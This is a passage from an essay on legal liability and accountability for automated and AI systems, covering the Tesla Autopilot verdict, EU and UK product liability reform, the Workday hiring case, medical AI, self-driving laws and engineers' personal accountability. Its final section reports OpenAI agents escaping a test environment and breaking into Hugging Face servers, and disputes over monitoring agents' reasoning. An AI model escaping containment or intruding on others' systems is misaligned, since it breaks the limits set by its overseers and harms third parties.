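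Evidence on medical devices suggests that liability can either encourage or discourage innovation. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found in 2017 that US laws limiting healthcare providers' liability were associated with fewer patents for medical devices, perhaps because doctors had less reason to want safer equipment. In a later study, they found that a surge in lawsuits against suppliers of materials for implants greatly reduced innovation in implants. Those suppliers had little control over how others used their materials, so it made sense for them to leave the market.

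Tesla had far more control over the risk than those suppliers did, because it designed the lockout and could change it with a software update. The $43 million in compensation is therefore unlikely to discourage a company from offering useful driver assistance, and it gives the company a good reason to monitor drivers properly. The objection is stronger against the $200 million, because a company can't easily plan for a penalty almost five times the compensation it owes.

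### Europe's Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985, covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. National parliaments have to write it into national law. According to Mondaq, only Hungary had done so by June 2026, though ten other countries had published drafts.

Victims still have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered harm and that the defect caused it. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) sets out several changes that matter for AI:

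- Software counts as a product, whether it comes inside a car or runs in the cloud. The provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software that someone develops outside a business is exempt.
- A company can normally escape liability if the defect arose after the sale. It can't do so if the defect comes from an update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.
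- A court can order a company to disclose evidence once the victim has presented a plausible case.
- If the company doesn't disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also does so if the product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use or broke mandatory safety rules that exist to prevent that kind of harm. The company can try to prove otherwise.

The AI Act's design rules could make the last of these more useful. Once they apply, if a patient showed that a medical AI system broke the rule on human oversight, the maker would have to prove that the system was not defective. A court can also presume a defect if the victim shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

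Under Article 13, a third party's act or omission, such as an overseer's carelessness, does not reduce the maker's liability to the victim if a defect also contributed to the harm. The maker can try to recover part of the money from the third party under national law. The 1985 directive had the same rule, but it did not clearly cover software.

Suppose McGee's crash had happened in Spain with a car sold in 2027, and a court found the car defective. The carmaker would owe the bystanders full compensation, not 33 percent of it. European awards are usually much smaller than American ones, and punitive damages are rare, so the company would probably still pay far less than $243 million. But if the driver had no money or insurance, the company would bear the loss, rather than the victims. If the driver himself was hurt, Article 13 would let the court reduce or refuse his compensation because of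 his own fault.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of personal files. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so someone who misses out on a job or a loan because of a faulty score can't use it. Discrimination or a breach of privacy isn't enough by itself. These are among the main harms that human oversight of hiring and credit tools is supposed to prevent. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make it easier to prove that a company's carelessness with AI caused harm, but withdrew it in 2025.

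Countries can also differ on whether to allow a defence for risks that nobody could have discovered when the company sold the product. Germany and Sweden plan to keep this defence, while Finland does not. The defence would rarely help a company whose overseers stop paying attention, since researchers have known about that risk for decades.

### Britain's proposal to split the difference

Britain's product liability law dates from 1987 and does not clearly treat software as a product. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, an independent body that recommends legal reforms in England and Wales, proposed extending it to software and AI systems. The proposal would also cover design features of online platforms, such as infinite scroll and recommendation algorithms, which the EU directive does not expressly mention, according to The Legal 500's *AI, Apps, And Algorithms* (2026).

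Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* describes the most unusual proposal, which applies when a defect is exceptionally hard to prove. The company could either accept that the product was defective, in which case damages would start at 50 percent and the court could adjust them, or try to rebut a presumption of defect. For an injury worth £200,000, a company that isn't sure what its AI system did might prefer to start at £100,000, while a company with good records and a safe product would have reason to contest the claim. The proposal therefore rewards companies for keeping evidence of how their systems behave, but a victim with a strong case might receive only half of what they lost.

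None of this is law yet. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and final recommendations are likely in late 2027, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Law Commission Consults On Proposals For Major Reform Of Product Liability Law* (2026).

### Can a rejected applicant sue the software company?

Product liability offers little to people who lose a job opportunity, but discrimination law may help them. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's hiring software. He says they all rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggests no recruiter had read his application. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, in a federal court in California.

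US laws against discrimination in hiring apply to employers, employment agencies and the agents of employers. Workday argued that it was none of these, because it only supplied software and its customers made the decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency but let Mobley argue that it was an agent. He alleged that employers had handed part of their traditional role to Workday's software, which recommended some applicants and rejected others. Lin saw no good reason to treat handing the work to software differently from handing it to a person.

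In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age discrimination claim. The group could be very large, since Workday had said in a court filing that its software was involved in 1.1 billion rejections. Workday denies that its tools discriminate. The two rulings only allowed the claims to proceed, and the applicants still have to prove them.

Mobley doesn't have to show that a safer design existed, which is one difficulty in product liability. For his main claims, he also doesn't have to prove that Workday intended to discriminate. If a tool puts older applicants at a significant disadvantage, the company may have to justify its criteria.

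The ruling also limits how far a vendor can avoid liability by pointing to its customers' recruiters. If the tool only sorts applications and a recruiter reads all of them, Workday can plausibly say that the employer decides. If the tool rejects people whom no recruiter sees, that defence is much weaker. Vendors therefore have a reason to keep recruiters properly involved, although some might just add an "approve" button and risk a court examining how recruiters used it.

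### Doctors and device makers

In medicine, the overseer is often easier to sue than the maker. Suppose a brain-bleed detector misses a bleed and the radiologist misses it too. The patient can sue the radiologist for negligence, which requires showing that a reasonably careful radiologist would have seen the bleed. The hospital may also have to pay if it employs the radiologist. A claim against the maker usually requires evidence that the software was defective. One missed bleed doesn't prove a defect, because every detector misses some, so the patient may need an expert to show that a feasible design would have found this one.

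US law creates further obstacles. In many states, a device maker fulfils its duty to warn by adequately warning the doctor, who then has to decide how to respond. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked most state-law claims against makers of devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review. Most medical AI has reached the market through an easier route for products similar to existing ones, which generally doesn't give the maker this protection. But Michelle Mello and Neel Guha, after reviewing court decisions about software and injuries, warned in 2024 that vendors can also use contracts to make hospitals bear the cost of claims.

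Doctors can't avoid all legal risk by ignoring AI. If careful radiologists come to rely on a detector, a radiologist who refuses to use it may be negligent. A British group of legal experts has drafted a statement on when professionals may be liable for using AI or for failing to use it, according to Mondaq's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Consults On Draft Legal Statement*.

Neither option fully protects the doctor, since following a detector does not excuse missing an obvious bleed. In the EU, Article 13 will let patients claim the full amount from the maker when the software is defective and the doctor is careless. If the software is not defective, they will still have to claim against the doctor or hospital.

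### Laws that relieve the person in the seat

Some countries have decided in advance who is responsible for a self-driving vehicle. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise vehicles that can drive safely without anyone monitoring them. They must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software company, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives and must keep it up to standard. The government can fine the company, order it to correct faults, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

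The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, this person can't be guilty of offences such as speeding or careless driving. The car may signal them to take over, but it has to give them enough time. If they don't respond in time, they lose their immunity for what happens next. They also remain responsible for duties such as insurance and making sure children wear seat belts.

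A separate Act of 2018 covers compensation. If an insured vehicle causes an accident while lawfully driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then claim the money back from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to prove a design defect first. The person in the driving seat can normally claim too, unless the accident was entirely their own fault for letting the car drive itself when it wasn't appropriate.

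The 2024 Act also makes it an offence to market a vehicle in a way likely to mislead people about whether they need to monitor it. The offence would address one of the complaints about Tesla's marketing of Autopilot before a court had to consider what a particular driver believed. The government has been aiming to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

Germany has kept a human overseer but given that person a narrower job. Under a 2021 law, a driverless vehicle in an approved area must have "technical supervision", a person who can switch the vehicle off remotely or approve a manoeuvre it proposes. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously. The vehicle must detect its limits, alert the supervisor and, if necessary, stop somewhere safe. The supervisor must then respond, and contact the passengers if the vehicle has stopped.

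The vehicle's owner must make sure that someone does this work and must have insurance that also covers the supervisor. The owner is liable to victims even if the owner wasn't careless, up to a legal limit. The manufacturer must assess the risks, protect the vehicle against hacking and train the people who operate it. A supervisor who ignores an alarm can still be negligent, but supervisors aren't legally required to notice a danger that the vehicle never reported.

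Neither country's law would have protected McGee, because Autopilot required a driver to watch the road. Carmakers that sell such systems can still leave the monitoring to their customers, and a driver who looks away for a few seconds can bear 67 percent of the blame.

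## Are individual designers and engineers accountable, or only their companies?

Courts and regulators nearly always deal with the company rather than individual designers or engineers. In the Key Largo case, the jury divided the blame between George McGee and Tesla. Somebody at Tesla had decided that a driver who ignored Autopilot's warnings could turn the system back on by shifting into park and then into drive. The jurors did not have to identify that person or decide whether he or she owed the victims anything.

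### Why liability usually stops at the company

In most legal systems an employer is liable for the harm its employees carelessly cause in the course of their work. The employees may be liable too, but victims rarely sue them, because the company has more money and better insurance, and a victim may never learn which engineer made which decision. California requires employers to cover losses that employees suffer as a direct result of doing their jobs, so an engineer who lost a lawsuit there could often have the company pay the damages.

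Strict product liability falls on manufacturers and sellers, not on their staff. The EU's AI Act similarly places its design duties on the provider. A programmer who sells her own CV-screening tool is a provider, but if she builds the same tool as an employee, her company is the provider and the Act's fines don't apply to her.

Holding the company accountable is mostly sensible, since it sets the deadlines, collects the revenue and can repair the product for every customer. But a manager who cut the testing budget may have moved to another firm by the time the company is fined years later. Volkswagen puts the cost of its diesel scandal at about €33 billion. Under a 2021 settlement, its former chief executive Martin Winterkorn and Audi's former chief Rupert Stadler were to pay €15.3 million between them, about 0.05 percent of that cost. A German court has since overturned Stadler's part of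 the settlement because shareholders did not get enough information about his wealth, according to cash.ch's *Gericht kippt Volkswagens Deal mit früherem Audi-Chef*.

Designers who are not liable to victims are still accountable to their employer, which can refuse them a promotion or fire them. But the employer is more likely to ask a product manager to explain a missed launch date than to explain why radiologists keep overlooking a warning.

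### An engineer in prison and a pilot acquitted

James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer, went to prison for helping the company cheat on US emissions tests. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Engineer Sentenced for His Role in Conspiracy*, he and his colleagues realised around 2006 that their new diesel engine could not meet US emissions limits. They wrote software to detect official tests and cheat on them, and Liang calibrated it to recognise the driving patterns of the US tests. He attended some of the meetings where colleagues told regulators that the cars complied, and he helped to keep up the deception after an independent study found much higher emissions on the road.

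Liang pleaded guilty to conspiracy and cooperated with investigators. In 2017 a judge in Detroit sentenced him to 40 months in prison and fined him $200,000, ten times what prosecutors had asked for (DW). In May 2025 a German court convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud. Jens Hadler, who had led diesel-engine development, received four and a half years, and Hanno Jelden, another senior engineer, received two years and seven months (Bloomberg Law, *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal*, 2025). The highest-ranking of the four received the shortest sentence, which was suspended (Connor, *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal*, 2025).

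Mark Forkner was Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX. His job included telling the US aviation regulator how the new plane differed from the old one, so that it could decide how much training pilots needed. In *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that he learned of an important change to MCAS, the flight-control software, in November 2016 and hid it. The regulator then deleted MCAS from its report, and the airlines' manuals did not mention it.

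In March 2022 a Texas jury took less than two hours to acquit Forkner. His lawyers had argued that Boeing's engineers never told him about the changes and that he was a scapegoat, according to *Former Boeing test pilot found not guilty of deceiving FAA* (Koenig, 2022). *Flying* reported that one juror thought the case was more a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication". Boeing had already agreed to pay a settlement, in which it admitted that its technical pilots deceived the regulator, but prosecutors could not prove the deception against Forkner, the only Boeing employee they charged.

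The table compares the two men with a typical designer whose product makes oversight difficult.

| | Liang | Forkner | Designer of a poor oversight screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Admitted he knew the software was for cheating | Denied he knew about the changes | May suspect that overseers miss errors, but often has no figures |
| Deceit | Admitted helping to deceive regulators and customers | Alleged but not proved | Usually none |
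| Personal act | Calibrated the software | Dealt with the regulator himself | Chose a layout or default, often with many others |
| Outcome | 40 months in prison | Acquittal | Very unlikely to face charges |

Designers could face similar charges over a poor interface if they lied about it. For example, they might show inspectors a working stop button and then sell a version in which it doesn't work, or delete the results of a test in which recruiters missed most of a hiring tool's mistakes. But most poor interfaces result from haste, habit or a wish to keep the screen simple.

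Carelessness can also be a crime. Prosecutors in Arizona charged Rafaela Vasquez, Uber's backup driver, with negligent homicide without having to show that she had deceived anyone. They could in principle charge a designer with the same crime, but they would have to prove that the designer was extremely careless and that this carelessness caused the death, even though colleagues and the overseer also made decisions afterwards. Vasquez was alone in the car with a camera pointed at her. A brief lapse by an overseer is much easier to prosecute than a decision that a designer made in a meeting years earlier.

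### What power do designers have?

The moral case against designers is strongest when they knew about a danger and could have reduced it. Many designers, however, say they have limited power. Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, interviewed 21 people who developed AI in Australia, a third each from companies, the public sector and universities. The participants thought that lawmakers, employers and clients set a product's goals, and users and the machine itself shaped its effects after release. They accepted some responsibility for the work in between, though one said that somebody always tells you "what to do, not how to do it".

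How a product is built matters a great deal for human oversight. A bank may ask for a credit model with human review and leave the engineers to decide whether the loan officer sees the applicant's file or only a score. Another participant said that accountability did not come up in discussions with clients, because the clients didn't understand the algorithms well enough to ask about it. Engineers may therefore influence oversight more than they influence a product's purpose, because nobody else is paying attention to oversight.

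But they may not know who the overseer will be. Software developers divide large systems into modules so each person can work on one part without understanding the rest. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers and found that this division also affected what they felt responsible for. An engineer who built demonstrations of machine translation expected the next engineer to know about bias, and held the client who deployed the service ultimately responsible. Another compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment and whose customer makes a pipe that becomes a gun barrel.

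Building a modern AI product requires dividing the work, but oversight depends on several parts of that work at once. For example, one engineer chooses how often a brain-bleed detector raises an alarm, another designs the notification, and the hospital decides how many scans each radiologist reads. Each choice can look reasonable on its own, but together they can leave the radiologist with more alarms than she can check.

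Engineers who notice a problem may lack the authority to fix it. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 software engineers about their ethical concerns and interviewed 21 of them. One interviewee was working on software that rounded off the coordinates of properties, which could wrongly deny people flood insurance. He proposed a form of human oversight: besides yes and no, the software would answer "maybe" for homes near the boundary, so that someone would look at them again. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned.

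Another engineer refused to work on a rushed update to hospital software that he thought would endanger patients, and his managers reconsidered. Savings and seniority often made it easier for engineers to refuse, while dependants or a work visa tied to the job made it harder. Resigning didn't always stop the project, since the company could hire someone else. Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had concerns, so we can't infer from their study how common these conflicts are.

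Companies have since done more to support such work, but the main difficulties remain. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025. It found that practitioners had become more aware of possible harms and that toolkits and guidelines were more common, but many people still lacked the training and organisational support to use them well. Most of the studies relied on interviews and only two included controlled experiments, so the evidence is mainly practitioners' own accounts of their power. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), which also draws on interviews, similarly found that organisations often put efficiency before ethical reflection.

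*No One to Blame* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that when several roles or teams share responsibility, accountability can become so diluted that nobody is answerable for the outcome, and it treats accountability as impossible in such cases. This goes too far, because investigators established who had calibrated Volkswagen's software even though the conspiracy lasted almost ten years and involved people in two countries and an outside engineering firm. But the investigators could demand records and had the cooperation of a guilty engineer, two advantages that a victim of a bad hiring tool lacks.

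### Codes, licences, managers and signatures

To hold individuals accountable, the law needs a way to choose which ones. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests dividing responsibility among the organisations that supply and use AI according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. The same criteria would work inside a company, where they would usually assign more responsibility to the manager who set the budget and launch date than to the programmer who built the screen. Existing proposals for holding individuals accountable differ mainly in whom they would cover.

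Professional codes are the mildest way to hold individuals accountable. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society, tells its members to put the public good first and to evaluate the risks of their systems thoroughly. IEEE 7000, an engineering standard from 2021, describes a process for doing so. A team identifies the people a product will affect, works out what they value, turns those values into requirements and records how the design meets them. For a hiring tool, one requirement might be that recruiters can see every applicant. If the finished product hid low scorers by default, the record should show that someone had dropped the requirement.

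The best argument for codes of ethics is that they cost little to adopt and give engineers something to cite when they disagree with a manager, but the manager can still say no. In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill asked students and professional developers to respond to ethical dilemmas in software, and found that showing them the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) made no detectable difference to their decisions. The ACM can expel a member who breaks the code, but programmers don't need to be members to work.

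Licensing would give the profession more power. If the law required a licensed engineer to approve the oversight design of a medical AI system, a company could not get round a refusal by hiring someone unlicensed. An engineer who approved a dangerous design could lose the licence or face a malpractice claim, as a doctor can. But malpractice law generally compares professionals with their competent peers, and there is no settled standard for a good oversight screen. If most companies used the same ineffective "approve" button, an engineer who copied it might meet the legal standard. There has also been little demand for licences. The US licensing exam for software engineers began in 2013 and ended in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it.

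Britain's financial regulators hold senior managers accountable instead. Since 2016 banks have had to give the regulators a statement of what each senior manager is responsible for. If a bank breaks the rules in a manager's area, the regulators can fine that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it, without having to prove deceit. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many of them could not use their accounts properly. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. They also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620, because he had not done enough to make sure a supplier was ready.

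A similar rule for AI providers would put the duty on someone who can delay a launch or pay for testing, and would give a regulator one person to question about the whole product, however many modules it has. The main objection is that managers may spend their time building a file to prove they took reasonable steps. Small fines may also change little, and the system needs a regulator with enough staff to notice when a manager's area is going wrong.

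A recorded sign-off is simpler. Before release, a named person would sign a document that states what overseers will see and be able to change, how many planted errors they caught in tests, and which safer designs the company rejected. Under this rule, someone at Uber might have had to justify the one-second braking delay again after the company removed the second employee from each car. The best argument against it is that people often sign documents without reading them, just as users approve an AI agent's commands without reading them. Companies' lawyers may also discourage frank entries, because a victim's lawyers could later obtain them.

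A sign-off could do harm if the company gave the job to a junior engineer. She might have two days to review a product she can't change, under a manager who has already announced the launch date. After an accident, the company could use her signature to blame her. She would be a moral crumple zone on the design team, with as little control over the product as many overseers have. Licensing carries the same risk if the licensed engineer ranks far below the people who set the budget.

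The safest version would combine the last two proposals by having the senior manager sign and letting engineers attach objections that the manager could not remove. Nobody should have to sign without the power to postpone the release. An engineer who falsified a test would still be personally accountable, as Liang was for his part in the emissions fraud. This would not cover every bad decision, but it would avoid punishing people for decisions they had no power over.

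### Who protects an engineer who objects?

An engineer can attach an objection only if she can bear the consequences. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents at developers of the most powerful AI models. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the Act, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The largest developers must also provide a way to report anonymously.

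The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An interface that leads insurance doctors to deny claims wrongly would fall far short of that, and most designers' jobs do not involve assessing catastrophic risks. Someone who builds a hiring tool would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking but not complaints that a lawful design is bad.

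The EU's protection is broader. Since 2 August 2026, its whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act at companies of any kind. Employees, contractors and former staff can report to the company or directly to the authorities, as long as they have reasonable grounds to believe what they say. If a company then dismisses them and they go to court, the company has to prove it had another reason. They can go to the public only in some cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act or there is an imminent danger.

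However, the directive protects people who report breaches, and Article 14's rules on designing for human oversight do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. An engineer who reports next month that a hiring tool's design prevents effective oversight would not be reporting a breach of Article 14. The design might still break data protection law, which the directive also covers, but she would need a lawyer to tell her whether it does.

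### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, it became public that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety and on making models follow human intentions. That summer, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, investigate. Korbak was METR's main technical contact at OpenAI.

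Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the three fired researchers said they feared the company's communications about their dismissal had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly (Scripps News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

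OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns, and said it had never dismissed anyone for raising them. It also mentioned a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, without explaining it, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said it agreed with the researchers about preserving the ability to monitor models and was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

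Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has refused to give details that would let them check its version. Korbak says it did not give him details either. A company may have good reasons for keeping personnel matters private, and someone who raises a genuine safety concern can also mishandle confidential data. OpenAI has faced a similar dispute before. KFGO reported that it fired a safety executive who had opposed letting ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false".

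SB 53 might not help the three researchers even if their account is accurate, because it does not list outside evaluators such as METR among the recipients to whom disclosures are protected. Korbak's earlier warnings inside the company might qualify, but only if he made them to the right people and they concerned a danger or breach that the law covers. Whichever side is right, engineers still at OpenAI will probably be more careful about what they tell outside evaluators, because they don't know what the three did wrong. The company could reduce that uncertainty without publishing personnel files by showing its evidence to an arbitrator both sides accept.
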